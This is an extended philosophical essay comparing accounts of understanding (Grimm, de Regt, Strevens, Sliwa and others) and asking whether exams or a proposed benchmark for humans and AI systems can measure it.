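Some explanations don't mention causes at all. St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence was part of his goodness, not something that brought it about. Grimm takes this example from David-Hillel Ruben and responds by widening his account from causes to dependence in general, an idea he finds in Jaegwon Kim. For example, a whole depends on its parts, and Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death, though no force passed from him to her. Grimm is happy to call all of these causes in a broad sense, and treats the choice between "cause" and "dependence" as a matter of terminology.

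The Internet Encyclopedia accepts that this helps with understanding why 2 × 2 = 4, but doubts that it helps with understanding a whole subject, since people who want to understand chemistry don't usually care what caused chemistry. This objection seems to miss Grimm's point. His map of the US House of Representatives shows how bills, amendments, committees and leaders depend on one another, not what brought the House into being. A map of chemistry would presumably show how elements, bonds and reactions depend on one another.

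Mathematics is harder for Grimm, because what-if questions are about how things would be if something were different, and mathematical truths couldn't have been different. An examiner can often get round this by changing the case instead of the mathematical truth. The equation x² − 4x + c = 0 has two real solutions when c is 3. A pupil who understands why can say that there will be only one if c rises to 4 and none if it rises to 5. But nobody can say what would follow if 7 were not prime, even though many people understand why it is. Grimm's questions can therefore test understanding of much of mathematics, though probably not all of it.

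### Redrawing the map

Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account also treats understanding as something one does with a representation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, a person understands a thing, on this account, if she has a mental representation of it that she can modify in useful ways. When needed, she can produce a slightly different representation and draw good conclusions from it. She can also correct small mistakes in the one she has.

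Grimm's examiner changes the values on the map, and Wilkenfeld's would also test whether Ben can change the map itself. Suppose an electrician gives the heater its own battery, so that it comes on whenever the pump runs, even without mains power. Ben has to remove the arrow from the power to the heater by altering one of his twelve entries. He can then say that the water would now be warm in a power cut if someone turned the crank. Anna would have to correct 27 rows, and without a map she couldn't tell which ones. An examiner could also give students a faulty map, describe how the tub behaves, and ask them to find the mistake.

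For Wilkenfeld, as for Wei, the standard a person has to meet rises with the expertise of the people around her, so a student who understands the French Revolution in an introductory class may not count as understanding it among experts. J. Adam Carter objects that we should still credit her with a lower degree of understanding there. His version is easier for an examiner to use, since the examiner can report how much a student can do and let others decide whether it is enough. Wilkenfeld would also need to add that the representation must be roughly true, since the shaman in the café could easily revise his story. Christoph Kelp objects by imagining someone who knows everything and does nothing with it, which is a problem for every account that makes understanding an ability.

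### Knowing one when you see one

All these accounts concern what a person can do with an explanation once she has it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, asks whether she knows what the explanation is about. He says that to grasp an explanation, one must grasp the properties it mentions and how they fit together, and that to grasp a property is to be able to recognise instances of it. A dog owner grasps what a dog is because she can recognise one, even if she doesn't know what biologists think makes something a dog.

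He uses the block on the ramp as an example. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the ramp also pushes on it at right angles to the ramp's surface, and the two forces together point down the slope. Beginners find this push hard to believe in, because a ramp doesn't seem to be doing anything. With practice they learn to draw the arrow for a ramp, but in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a ladder leaning against a wall, they leave such arrows out or put them in the wrong places. These students have a correct explanation of the sliding block and know that it is correct, but they only weakly grasp one of the forces in it.

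Strevens thinks a person's grasp of something improves as she recognises instances of it more accurately and in greater variety. She must also be able to recognise them without help. After the war, physics laboratories hired people to search photographs for particle tracks. A talented scanner could reliably pick out protons with little idea what a proton was. Strevens doesn't count this as grasping protons, because the scanner depended on someone else to produce the photographs and wouldn't have known how to produce them herself.

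So Strevens's examiner would present unfamiliar cases, without labels or hints, and ask which of them have the property. He wouldn't ask what follows from having it. Hills gives credit for that too, but Strevens thinks grasp doesn't require it. A child who has just learned what a prime number is can check whether 41 is one and do almost nothing else with the idea, yet she knows exactly what she is thinking about. Strevens adds that the properties in scientific theories are usually invisible, and that people can recognise them only by reasoning from their causes and effects. In science, then, his test and Grimm's will often require the same knowledge.

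Someone can still recognise the parts of a system without seeing how they depend on one another. She might be able to pick out the pump, the timer and the heater in any hot tub and have no idea what a power cut would do. Strevens can say that she grasps the parts but not the causal structure that joins them, and he describes grasping the properties as a first step towards understanding. He suggests that grasping a structure, like grasping a property, consists in being able to recognise it, but he only sketches this idea. For now, Grimm's questions test grasp of structure more directly.

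Strevens also raises a difficulty for his own test. Suppose mathematicians define a "thrime" as a prime number between 15 and 30. A beginner who doesn't know the definition learns that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29. She can now recognise every thrime without error, but she has hardly any grasp of what a thrime is. Strevens therefore revises his account so that recognition counts only if it comes from the same knowledge that lets a person think about the property. The beginner fails this revised test because she recognises thrimes from a list that is unrelated to the word she uses to think about them.

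This gives the right verdict, but the examiner can't see where her answers come from, and she will reply to any number he shows her exactly as a mathematician would. He could find her out by asking which numbers would have been thrimes if the mathematicians had chosen the range from 30 to 45, but that is a what-if question. Her list doesn't help her reach the answer, which is 31, 37, 41 and 43.

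## De Regt: intelligible theories, and the tests built on them

Hills and Grimm mean their accounts to cover charity and spilled coffee as well as science. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University in the Netherlands, writes only about science. He asks what scientists must be able to do with a theory before it helps them understand anything. He first worked out an answer with Dennis Dieks and set it out at length in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He has since helped design a test of understanding that both people and machines could take.

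### Two criteria

De Regt calls his main criterion the Criterion for Understanding Phenomena, or CUP. A phenomenon P is scientifically understood if and only if there is an explanation of P that

1. is based on an intelligible theory T, and
2. "conforms to the basic epistemic values of empirical adequacy and internal consistency".

An explanation is empirically adequate if it agrees with what people observe, and internally consistent if it does not contradict itself. Kareem Khalifa, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that de Regt calls these values rather than strict requirements because scientists may rank and apply them differently from case to case. Every explanation still needs some of both.

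De Regt defines the intelligibility of a theory as the value that scientists attach to the qualities that make it easier to use. These qualities include simplicity, an appeal to causes, and being easy to picture. This definition doesn't provide a way to find out whether a theory is intelligible, so de Regt adds a second criterion, CIT₁. A theory T, in one or more of its representations, is intelligible for scientists in a context C if "they can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The context includes the period, the discipline and the scientists' training.

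CIT₁ gives a sufficient condition for intelligibility, whereas CUP gives a necessary and sufficient condition for understanding. Scientists who can see the consequences of a theory in this way find it intelligible, but those who can't may find it intelligible in some other way. The subscript leaves room for further criteria, though de Regt hasn't supplied any. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, objects that CIT₁ therefore can't serve as a test of whether a theory is intelligible. She adds that seeing the consequences looks more like a sign of intelligibility than a condition for it. The second point isn't a problem for an examiner, who is looking for signs anyway. The first is more serious, because it means that he may use CIT₁ to pass a student but not to fail one.

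### Heating a gas

De Regt's standard example is the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas consists of a vast number of molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. Suppose someone heats a gas in a closed steel vessel. The molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder. They also hit them more often, because they take less time to cross the vessel. So the pressure rises. Anyone who can reason like this has recognised a characteristic consequence of the theory without using numbers. She can also apply the theory to other cases. If someone pushes in a piston while keeping the temperature the same, the molecules have less far to travel between hits, so the pressure also rises.

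The exact calculation follows the same steps. A molecule of mass m that moves at speed v between two walls a distance L apart hits a given wall once every 2L/v seconds. Each bounce reverses its motion and transfers a momentum of 2mv to the wall. The average force is the momentum divided by the time, or mv²/L. For N molecules flying in all directions in a vessel of volume V, the pressure comes to

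P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The speed is squared because it matters twice, once for how hard the molecules hit and once for how often. And since ⟨v²⟩ is proportional to the temperature above absolute zero (−273 °C), heating the gas from 20 to 80 °C raises the pressure by about a fifth.

Someone who reasons only in words will get the direction of the change but not its size. A memorised formula gives the size, but the person using it may have no idea why there is a square in it. De Regt doesn't deny that physicists need to calculate, but he thinks that a physicist who could only calculate would not yet have the feel for the theory that lets her pick the right calculation.

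### Why there is no rulebook

De Regt also discusses why an aeroplane stays up. Bernoulli's principle links faster-moving air to lower pressure, and air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath. A student can know both facts and still not have an explanation, because she has to put them together into an argument. De Regt thinks this takes a skill that no set of rules can replace.

Höhl sets out his reasons in *Scientific Understanding*. Scientists who build a model have to decide what to put in and what to leave out. Either no general rules cover every such decision, or there are so many that choosing among them would itself take skill. For example, physicists can treat molecules as points when they study the air in a tyre, but not when they study a gas that is about to turn into a liquid. A rule telling them to ignore the size of molecules that are far apart would help only someone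 who could judge what counts as far. Hills has a similar argument about people who know a moral principle and can't see what falls under it. De Regt adds that scientists often can't fully state the reasons for such judgements. Their intuitions can still be reliable if the subject is regular enough and they have had plenty of practice.

This is a good argument against the idea that a student could look the skill up in a manual, but it doesn't show that what happens in the student's head follows no rules. A computer runs entirely on rules, yet one that has learned from examples can make judgements that no programmer wrote down. De Regt presumably has to accept this distinction, or there would be no point in his testing machines.

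Because the skills come from training, different scientists find different theories intelligible. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin thought that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. That standard worked well for physicists who had grown up with springs, gears and fluids, but it failed for quantum theory. Erwin Schrödinger still wanted theories that people could picture, while other physicists learned to manage without pictures. De Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics and finds that mechanical models and pictures each helped some scientists use their theories, but that no one quality helped all of them. He regards such qualities as tools, useful only to people who know how to handle them.

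An examiner therefore can't judge a question without knowing who will be answering it. Working out what happens to the heated gas takes skill for a pupil who has just heard of molecules, but most physics students have read the answer in a textbook.

### Understanding without truth

Hills requires a correct explanation, and Grimm requires a map reliably connected to the world, but de Regt drops the requirement of truth altogether. In the abstract of his article *Scientific understanding*, he observes that scientists often gain understanding from theories and models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is strictly false, but engineers still use it to send probes to other planets. De Regt argues that if understanding required truth, much of past and present science would have given us none.

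Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist, is a harder case. He believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman, 2012) discusses J. D. Trout's view that explanations must be at least approximately true, which implies that Priestley didn't understand combustion. De Regt can give a more qualified answer. Priestley could use his theory to work out that a candle under a jar would go out, because the air in the jar could absorb only so much phlogiston. But the theory also suggests that metals should get lighter when they burn, and they get heavier. His theory was intelligible and agreed with some observations but not others, so it seems reasonable to credit him with a little understanding. The shaman in the café does worse, because his theory is easy to use but gets the what-if questions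 wrong.

Khalifa objects that this allows just-so stories, which people invent to fit facts they already know. Such a story can be easy to follow, consistent, and in agreement with everything observed so far. De Regt's best reply is probably that a story made up to fit old facts has few consequences for new ones, so nobody can do much with it. That seems right for most just-so stories, but the reply relies on new cases to expose them, and CUP doesn't mention new cases.

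Khalifa also criticizes de Regt for accepting that, in some contexts, the length of a shadow can explain the height of the flagpole that casts it. We can calculate the height from the shadow, but the flagpole would not change if the shadow got longer in the evening. Asking Grimm's questions about dependence therefore reveals a mistake that checking for agreement with observation would miss.

### Too demanding, or not demanding enough?

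The case of Christiaan Huygens raises a problem about what "intelligible" means. Huygens was among the best physicists in Europe when Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. He thought that bodies could act on one another only by contact, so he found the idea of attraction across empty space absurd. Yet he could follow Newton's theory perfectly well, both in outline and in its calculations. If a theory is intelligible only to scientists whose standards of explanation it meets, Huygens should have been unable to understand it.

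This objection applies to the earlier version of the account, which de Regt wrote with Dieks. CIT₁ as he now states it gives a better result. Huygens could see what followed from Newton's theory, so the theory was intelligible to him, and he rejected only the claim that it described how nature works. But this reply separates being able to use a theory from valuing the qualities that make it usable, and de Regt's definition combines the two. Only the ability to use the theory matters for a test, so Huygens would have done well on a test of Newton's theory even though he rejected it as a description of nature.

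Newman thinks de Regt asks for too much. He imagines someone who knows Bernoulli's principle and how air flows round a wing, and can see that together they imply that the plane stays up. This person is hopeless at producing derivations, but can recognise good ones produced by others. Newman says this person surely understands why the plane stays up. He draws on the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who distinguishes comprehending a text from solving problems. Readers who comprehend an explanation build a mental model of what causes what in the situation, more or less automatically. To work out how fast a larger plane must fly, they would have to build a new model, which takes deliberate effort and different mental processes. Newman holds that understanding requires only the first kind of model, as long as it contains the right causal and logical connections.

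De Regt can reply that he never asked for derivations. CIT₁ requires people only to recognise qualitative consequences, for example that the plane will start to sink if it slows down and nothing else changes. Newman's man can presumably do that if he has really built a model of the situation. Newman anticipates this reply and says that such knowledge is too thin to count as *scientific* understanding. He mentions someone who can see that lift grows linearly as a plane speeds up, but lift actually grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the lift. The slip rather supports Newman's point, because someone can be right about the direction of a change and wrong about its size, and a purely qualitative question won't reveal the error. So Newman and de Regt disagree mostly about how much understanding counts as "scientific", and less about whether it takes an ability.

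Qualitative reasoning also doesn't seem necessary for understanding. None of the six abilities on Hills's list requires reasoning without calculation. A student might be unable to say anything about a heated gas until she has written down the equation, but then explain the result correctly and handle every new case in the same laborious way. She is slow and may well lack the feel that de Regt admires, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't understand. De Regt doesn't have to deny that she understands, since CIT₁ is only a sufficient condition, but again he has no other criterion to apply to her.

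Others doubt that understanding requires a theory. In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang argue that experiments can provide understanding, and so can laws that describe a regularity without describing the mechanism behind it. Under Boyle's law, for example, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and people used the law long before they had good evidence of molecules. According to Höhl, de Regt replies that he counts as a theory any collection of principles that guides observation and model-building, however loosely scientists have stated them. This meets the objection by making his criterion easier to satisfy. Khalifa thinks the criterion is too easy to satisfy, because de Regt excludes intelligent design for lacking principles that yield good explanations but accepts the loose principles of psychology and sociology.

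### A teacher, a student and a referee

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, a group of physicists, chemists and computer scientists, were the first to turn de Regt's account into a test for machines. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), they begin by imagining an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would still want to know how the predictions came about and to get a feeling for what follows in particular situations. They chose de Regt's theory because one can apply it by looking at what scientists do with an idea, without inspecting their methods.

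Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a machine can contribute to understanding. It can act as a microscope by simulating things that nobody can observe, or it can produce surprising results that give scientists ideas. In both cases the scientists do the understanding. A machine could also understand something itself, but by 2022 they had found no example of this in the literature, and the dozens of scientists they surveyed hadn't given them one.

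Krenn and colleagues give two conditions, either of which they consider sufficient for a machine to have gained scientific understanding. The first is that the machine can recognise a theory's qualitative consequences without exact computation, as in CIT₁, and can also use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. They combine the two in a test. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their non-trivial explanations apart in a variety of contexts, the teacher understands the theory.

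De Regt and three co-authors point out in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) that a good teacher will fail the test if the student is a bad learner. A teacher who understands nothing may pass, because two equally wrong explanations are as hard to tell apart as two equally good ones. Different referees may also reach different results, since nobody has specified which contexts to use or what makes one explanation better than another.

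Suppose Anna teaches her sentence about the tides to her cousin. The referee hears the same sentence from both of them and can't find any difference in quality. Krenn and colleagues could say that the sentence doesn't count because it is trivial. But to decide that, the referee has to judge the explanation on its own merits, and if he can do that, he can test Anna without involving her cousin.

Barman and colleagues therefore remove the referee. The student takes a test, has a lesson, and then takes a second test on the same material with different questions. The rise in the score measures how well the teacher teaches, and a separate test measures how well the teacher understands. This is clearly an improvement, because it no longer confuses teaching with understanding. But the result depends heavily on the questions. If the second test covers only what came up in the lesson, Anna's cousin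 will improve a great deal.

### A mass on a spring

Barman and colleagues propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark, or SUB. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, but they intend this one for people as well. They replace de Regt's criteria with a scale, on which how well a person or system understands a phenomenon depends on three things. What-questions test how far it has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, why-questions test how far it can generate consistent and empirically adequate explanations, and what-if questions test how far it can correctly infer what would happen in a broad range of other circumstances.

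One of their examples is a mass that bobs up and down on a spring. An examiner might ask the following:

| Level | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What does the spring constant measure? | How hard the spring pulls back for each metre of stretch |
| Why | Why does a heavy mass bob more slowly than a light one on the same spring? | The spring pulls equally hard on both at a given stretch, and the same pull accelerates a heavy mass less |
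| What if | What would happen to the time per bob if we took the spring and the mass to the moon? | Nothing, because the stiffness of the spring and the mass stay the same |

The time for one complete bob is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k the spring constant. A mass of half a kilogram on a spring with a constant of 50 newtons per metre takes about 0.63 seconds. Gravity doesn't appear in the formula, so the mass would bob at the same rate on the moon, though the spring would hang less far down. Students who think of a pendulum, which swings more slowly on the moon, will get this wrong.

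Barman and colleagues suggest two sorts of what-if question. One changes a quantity in the model, such as the spring constant. If the spring were four times as stiff, each oscillation would take half as long. The other introduces something from outside the model, for example by asking what happens if the spring breaks. The formula doesn't apply to a broken spring, and a student has to notice that before she can say that the mass will fall.

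An anonymous reviewer asked why what-if questions wouldn't be enough. Barman and colleagues reply that anyone who can answer them should also be able to answer the why-questions, but that the reverse doesn't hold. They say a test with only what-if questions couldn't distinguish someone who understands a little from someone who understands nothing. Including what-questions also partly answers an objection in *Understanding Physics* (2021) that both Grimm and de Regt neglect such questions.

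The first part of the reply is doubtful. A simple program that simulates springs could answer any number of questions about stiffness and mass without being able to explain anything. The oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagined could do the same for all of particle physics. De Regt's original criterion excluded such a program because it required consequences that people can see without exact calculation. Barman and colleagues dropped that condition when they recast the ability as answering what-if questions, perhaps because an examiner who sees only the answers can't tell how a machine reached them. So besides detecting beginners, the why-questions are the part of the test that the simulation would fail.

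### Weights, thresholds and secrets

Barman and colleagues would weight some questions more than others, but they don't say what the weights should be, and that choice can determine who is judged to understand better. Suppose that Anna gets 90% of the what-questions right, 40% of the why-questions and 10% of the what-if questions, while Ben gets 50%, 70% and 80%. With weights of 70, 20 and 10%, Anna scores 72 and Ben 57. With weights of 20, 30 and 50%, Anna scores 35 and Ben 71.

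The pass mark is also undecided. Barman and colleagues would let it vary with the context, and they admit that experts may disagree on it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) adapts de Regt's ideas to technology and shows why one pass mark might not be enough. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. De Jong and De Haro would ask different what-if questions of people who operate a device, people who design it and people who look for new uses for it. A hot tub's owner should know what happens if the timer fails, and the engineer who designs it should also know what happens if she moves the heater. This is sensible, but it gives several measures of understanding when the benchmark was meant to give one, and de Jong and De Haro don't try to quantify any of them.

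Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write the questions, possibly with help from language models, and an independent community of experts to supervise the benchmark as an open project. They also want to keep the answers off the internet so that a machine can't look them up. But the more people write, check and discuss the questions, the harder it is to keep the answers secret. Barman and colleagues would also like to include questions nobody can answer yet, and mark the responses once scientists have found the answers, as a way of detecting understanding that no human has.

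Nobody seems to have built the benchmark so far. In January 2025, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025), again including de Regt, wrote in *Large Physics Models* that no existing benchmark specifically targeted scientific understanding, and they mentioned the SUB only as a proposal. They also warned that test questions tend to end up in models' training data, and recommended leaving some questions unpublished. They listed as a question for philosophers whether AI models built for physics could truly understand it or would only be tools for physicists.

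That November, De Regt gave a long interview to Paul Middlebrooks for the podcast Brain Inspired. Middlebrooks writes in his notes that De Regt and his colleagues had begun to work on whether there could be a benchmark for degrees of understanding. He explains that De Regt takes the idea seriously because, on his account, understanding doesn't depend on conscious awareness or truth. De Regt and his co-authors had argued in 2024 that we shouldn't deny understanding to language models merely because they work by predicting the next word. Like Ylikoski, they think understanding should be judged by performance, in people as well as machines.

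Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, also treats understanding as a skill, but he distinguishes skills from mere abilities, partly because people have some cognitive control over when and how they use a skill. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm can have this kind of understanding, although scientists can use algorithms to increase their own. A perfect score on the SUB wouldn't refute him, because showing what a machine can do doesn't establish whether it has that control.

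## The argument against finite tests, and whether understanding is an ability

De Regt and his colleagues want to measure understanding with a fixed set of questions. But their starting point, that understanding is an ability, also seems to lead to an argument that no such test can work:

1. Understanding is an ability.
2. We can observe an ability only in performance.
3. The performances that show understanding are open-ended, in that nobody can list them all in advance.
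4. A mimic, which produces the right behaviour without having the ability, can pass any finite test.
5. An optimizer, meaning a person, institution or training process that changes what is tested so as to raise the score, will produce such a mimic whenever that is the cheaper way to score.

So no finite test that an optimizer targets captures understanding.

This argument is a reconstruction. Hills, Grimm and de Regt between them supply most of the first three steps, but none of them makes the argument, and de Regt presumably rejects its conclusion. Steps 4 and 5 generalise from the case of Anna, who can learn twenty answers by heart and will do so if that takes less effort than learning how the tides work. The conclusion goes slightly further than the premises allow, because step 5 covers only cases in which mimicry takes less effort than understanding. The argument therefore does not apply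 to a test that is harder to fake than to pass honestly.

"Captures" could also mean either that a pass proves the student understands or that a pass is good evidence that he does. On the first reading, the conclusion is true but unsurprising. A driving test doesn't prove that someone can drive either, since he may have been lucky. We still give him a licence because people who pass mostly drive better than people who fail. On the second reading, the conclusion is more interesting but harder to establish. Even if a mimic could pass, a pass can be good evidence as long as few of those who pass are mimics. So this stronger version depends mainly on the claim that optimizers make mimics common.

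Both versions start from the claim that understanding is an ability. Many philosophers deny this and think that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon includes among them James Woodward, whose what-if questions the ability theorists rely on, and Grimm himself, who thinks the knowledge is of an unusual kind. If understanding is just knowing enough of the right facts, perhaps an examiner can check whether a student knows them.

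### Knowing enough

Sliwa (2014) argues in *Understanding and Knowing* that a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows why it happened. The obvious counterexample is Pritchard's case of a boy who, in Sliwa's version, learns from his father that faulty wiring caused a fire. They seem to know the same thing, but only the father understands why the fire happened, so understanding seems to require something besides knowledge.

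Sliwa denies that they know the same thing. The father already knew that frayed cables throw sparks, that heaters set curtains alight and that people burn down houses for the insurance. When he learns that the wiring was at fault, he can rule out the heater and insurance fraud, and he wonders only whether it was a fuse or a cable. The boy can rule out much less from the same sentence, perhaps only that somebody set the fire on purpose. He can't rule out, for example, that the television blew up.

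On this view, understanding something better means knowing more about it. If the boy has no idea what wiring is, he doesn't understand the fire, but Sliwa says he doesn't know why it happened either. He knows only that something grown-ups call "faulty wiring" was to blame. Anna may be in the same position with "gravitational pull". But if she has some idea of what gravity does, she understands the tides a little, and Ben understands them better because he knows more.

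Sliwa also appeals to how we talk. It sounds contradictory to say that Ben understands why the tides rise but doesn't know why they do. Some sentences sound odd only because of who is speaking. For example, nobody can sensibly say "It is raining but I don't know that it is", though anyone can wonder whether it is raining without their knowing it. The sentence about Ben sounds just as bad after "if", so Sliwa concludes that it really is a contradiction.

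Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, offers another explanation. Knowledge and understanding usually come together, so speakers assume they are the same thing, and a sentence that separates them sounds wrong even if it is true. But then it seems it should sound equally wrong to say that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, and Sliwa admits that this sounds fine. She explains this by saying that we sometimes say a person knows why when he knows only that a certain sentence is true. Even if she is right about all these sentences, the apparent contradiction shows only that understanding requires knowledge. Understanding could still be an ability, as driving a taxi without a map is, though that also requires a lot of knowledge.

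In later work, which Palmira also discusses, Sliwa says that understanding requires enough knowledge, and that the context determines how much is enough. For example, a doctor and a layperson might both learn that a friend has died of small cell lung cancer. The doctor can rule out other cancers that the layperson has never heard of, so in a conversation among doctors, only the doctor counts as understanding the death. Palmira thinks this leads to an infinite regress, because a person must know something about a context to rule out the possibilities that matter in it. To know enough about the context, she must rule out further possibilities, and then she needs to know which of those matter.

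Doctors seem unlikely to face this regress. A doctor thinks of the right diseases because years of practice have taught her to, without first working out what sort of conversation she is in. Her trained habit isn't luck, though Palmira says that anyone who considered the right possibilities without knowing anything about the context would be doing so by luck. The habit also looks very much like an ability, so anyone who uses it to stop the regress relies on the kind of thing Sliwa hoped to do without.

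Suppose Sliwa is right anyway. Then each answer that Anna has crammed from a reliable source is something she knows, and if she knows what it means, she understands slightly more than before. If she learned all 729 answers about the hot tub, Sliwa could hardly deny that she understood it rather well. But examiners treat the result of a twenty-question exam as evidence of much more than knowledge of twenty facts. If Anna has learned those twenty answers and nothing else, she knows less than 3% of what Ben can work out, yet they both get full marks. So replacing "ability" with "body of knowledge" doesn't fix the test, because the examiner still sees only a few answers and Anna can still prepare for exactly those.

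### A being that never infers

Hills would say that even all 729 answers aren't enough, because Anna might not see how they are connected. Christoph Kelp agrees that the connections matter, but he treats them as more things to know. According to Hubert and Malfatti's *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023), Kelp begins with the highest degree of understanding, which a person has if she knows everything there is to know about a phenomenon and her knowledge is as well connected as it can be.

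The example is a cannonball falling to the ground. Newton's law gives it a constant acceleration g, so after it falls from a height h, its speed v satisfies v² = 2gh. A student can also start from the conservation of energy. A ball of mass m loses potential energy mgh and gains kinetic energy ½mv², and setting these equal gives v² = 2gh again. For a fall of 20 metres, both methods give about 20 metres per second. A student could know both methods and think it a coincidence that they agree. She would not see that one follows from the other, because the force on the ball multiplied by the distance it falls equals the kinetic energy it gains.

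Kelp thinks that a being that knew everything would understand even if it never inferred anything. If so, understanding can't consist in drawing conclusions, and we need the abilities that Hills and Grimm emphasize only because we know so little.

This objection to step 1 is weaker than it looks. A being that never infers anything may still be able to, just as a sleeping swimmer is still able to swim. Even if it can't, it can still answer every what-if question about the hot tub and explain the tides to a child, because it already knows all the answers. At most it lacks the two abilities on Hills's list that involve drawing a conclusion. To lack the rest, it would also have to be unable to answer questions, with its knowledge stored but inaccessible. It would then be unclear whether it knew anything, let alone understood it.

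Unlike this being, people have to work out most answers when a question comes up, so they need abilities even if the being doesn't. Palmira quotes an earlier formula of Kelp's that seems to allow for this. Under that formula, a person understands why something is so if she knows enough to ensure, or make it highly likely, that she would give a well-founded explanation of it. To say what someone would do is to describe her dispositions, and Palmira points out that the knowledge Kelp has in mind might even be know-how. An examiner who adopted this formula would ask for explanations, much as Hills's examiner does.

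Hubert and Malfatti's account of understanding includes an ability, though they might seem to go further than Kelp because they argue that even ideal understanding doesn't require grasping. They think "grasping" refers either to a feeling, which they consider irrelevant, or to being able to use what one knows. Their conditions concern how well a theory represents the phenomenon, whether it is true enough, whether a person has good reason to endorse it, how well it fits her other beliefs, and whether it is intelligible to her. The last condition, which they adapt from de Regt, covers the ability to use what one knows. They say, for instance, that a scientist whose measures against COVID-19 ended up spreading it probably didn't understand how it spread.

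### Abilities that knowledge needs anyway

Other critics accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these make it different from knowledge. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities "especially unspecial". On his account, as Hubert and Malfatti describe it, a person minimally understands why something happens if she believes an approximately correct explanation of it. Anna already meets this condition for the tides. Her understanding improves as she grasps more of the relevant explanations and the relations between them, and as her grasp of them comes closer to scientific knowledge, which scientists get by comparing an explanation with its rivals.

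An examiner who followed Khalifa could ask why we think the moon causes the tides and not the wind. Ben might point out that high tide comes about fifty minutes later each day, as the moon does. To see that this favours the moon, he needs only ordinary reasoning, the kind people use to work out who ate the last biscuit. If ordinary reasoning is always enough, an examiner might hope to test a student's reasoning and her knowledge of the tides separately and then combine the marks. That would be risky, because people who reason well about one subject often reason badly about another. Khalifa's point still doesn't threaten step 1, since ordinary reasoning is an ability too.

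Emily Sullivan thinks that plain knowledge requires such abilities too. She discusses a man whose house burned down because some old 9-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. To know that the batteries caused the fire, she suggests, he must also be right about slightly different cases, for example that smaller AA batteries wouldn't have started it. The ability to judge similar cases that Hills describes would then be part of knowing anything.

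Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, answers Sullivan with an example of the difference between using an ability to get knowledge and gaining an ability by understanding. Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that ammonia is polar because its molecule is shaped like a pyramid. Polar means that one end of the molecule is slightly negative. She has checked that the book is reliable, so she knows that what she read is true. But she inferred this from the book's reliability, and she may be unable to infer the polarity from the shape.

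To find out, Morita would ask her what would happen if the molecule were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the middle. Nitrogen attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does. In the pyramid, the nitrogen sits at the top and draws electrons upwards from all three hydrogens, which makes the top slightly negative. In a flat triangle, it would draw them inwards from three evenly spaced directions, so the effects would cancel and the molecule wouldn't be polar. Being good at choosing textbooks doesn't help with this question. Similarly, a man who believes a fire marshal about the batteries may have no idea what AA batteries would have done.

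Xingming Hu's version of the objection is harder to answer, because it concerns what-if questions directly. If a child pushed a toy car but couldn't say what would have happened had she not pushed it, we would doubt that she knew why it moved. Morita replies that she can answer because she already understands what a cause is. He gives the example of a car crash near his local station. He doesn't know what caused it, but he can say that it would have happened even if his cat had not sat on his keyboard. So a person can answer some what-if questions correctly without knowing the cause, let alone understanding it.

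Morita therefore looks for deeper questions. Bob has learned that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn anticlockwise because of the earth's rotation. He can say what would happen if the earth rotated the other way, since that takes little more than knowing what the sentence means. It is harder for him to say whether the rotation also decides how water swirls down a bathtub drain, because he has to see that it matters only for very large movements of air or water. Morita admits that he can't say exactly where the deeper questions begin, and he grants Hu that knowing a cause brings a rudimentary understanding.

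He also admits that if two students with the same background knowledge read the same book and only one comes to understand, their abilities must have differed beforehand. This puts his view closer to Khalifa's than he seems to think. Someone who can read maps and gets a map of Lisbon gains the ability to find her way around the city without needing a new kind of skill. Ben's understanding of the tides probably works in the same way. If so, Khalifa can say that Ben reasons about the tides as he reasons about everything else, and Morita can say that Ben can now do something that Anna can't.

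### At work, or only a symptom

The knowledge-based accounts make it less certain that understanding and the abilities are the same thing, though they don't show that understanding involves no ability. Hills leaves open whether the six abilities constitute understanding, so that someone who has them needs nothing more, or whether understanding is their ground, the state of mind that gives a person these abilities. Hubert and Malfatti seem to lean towards the second view when they say that people who understand a theory will naturally develop abilities to explain and predict with it. The same question arises about a wine glass. It is fragile because of how its atoms are bonded, and philosophers disagree about whether its fragility is that structure or only its disposition to break.

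If the abilities constitute understanding, an examiner who hears Ben explain what happens to the hot tub in a power cut is observing his understanding at work, like a swimming examiner watching someone swim. If understanding underlies the abilities, Ben's answer is more like a fever, which is a symptom of an infection. Doctors can also find an infection in a blood sample, sometimes when the patient has no fever.

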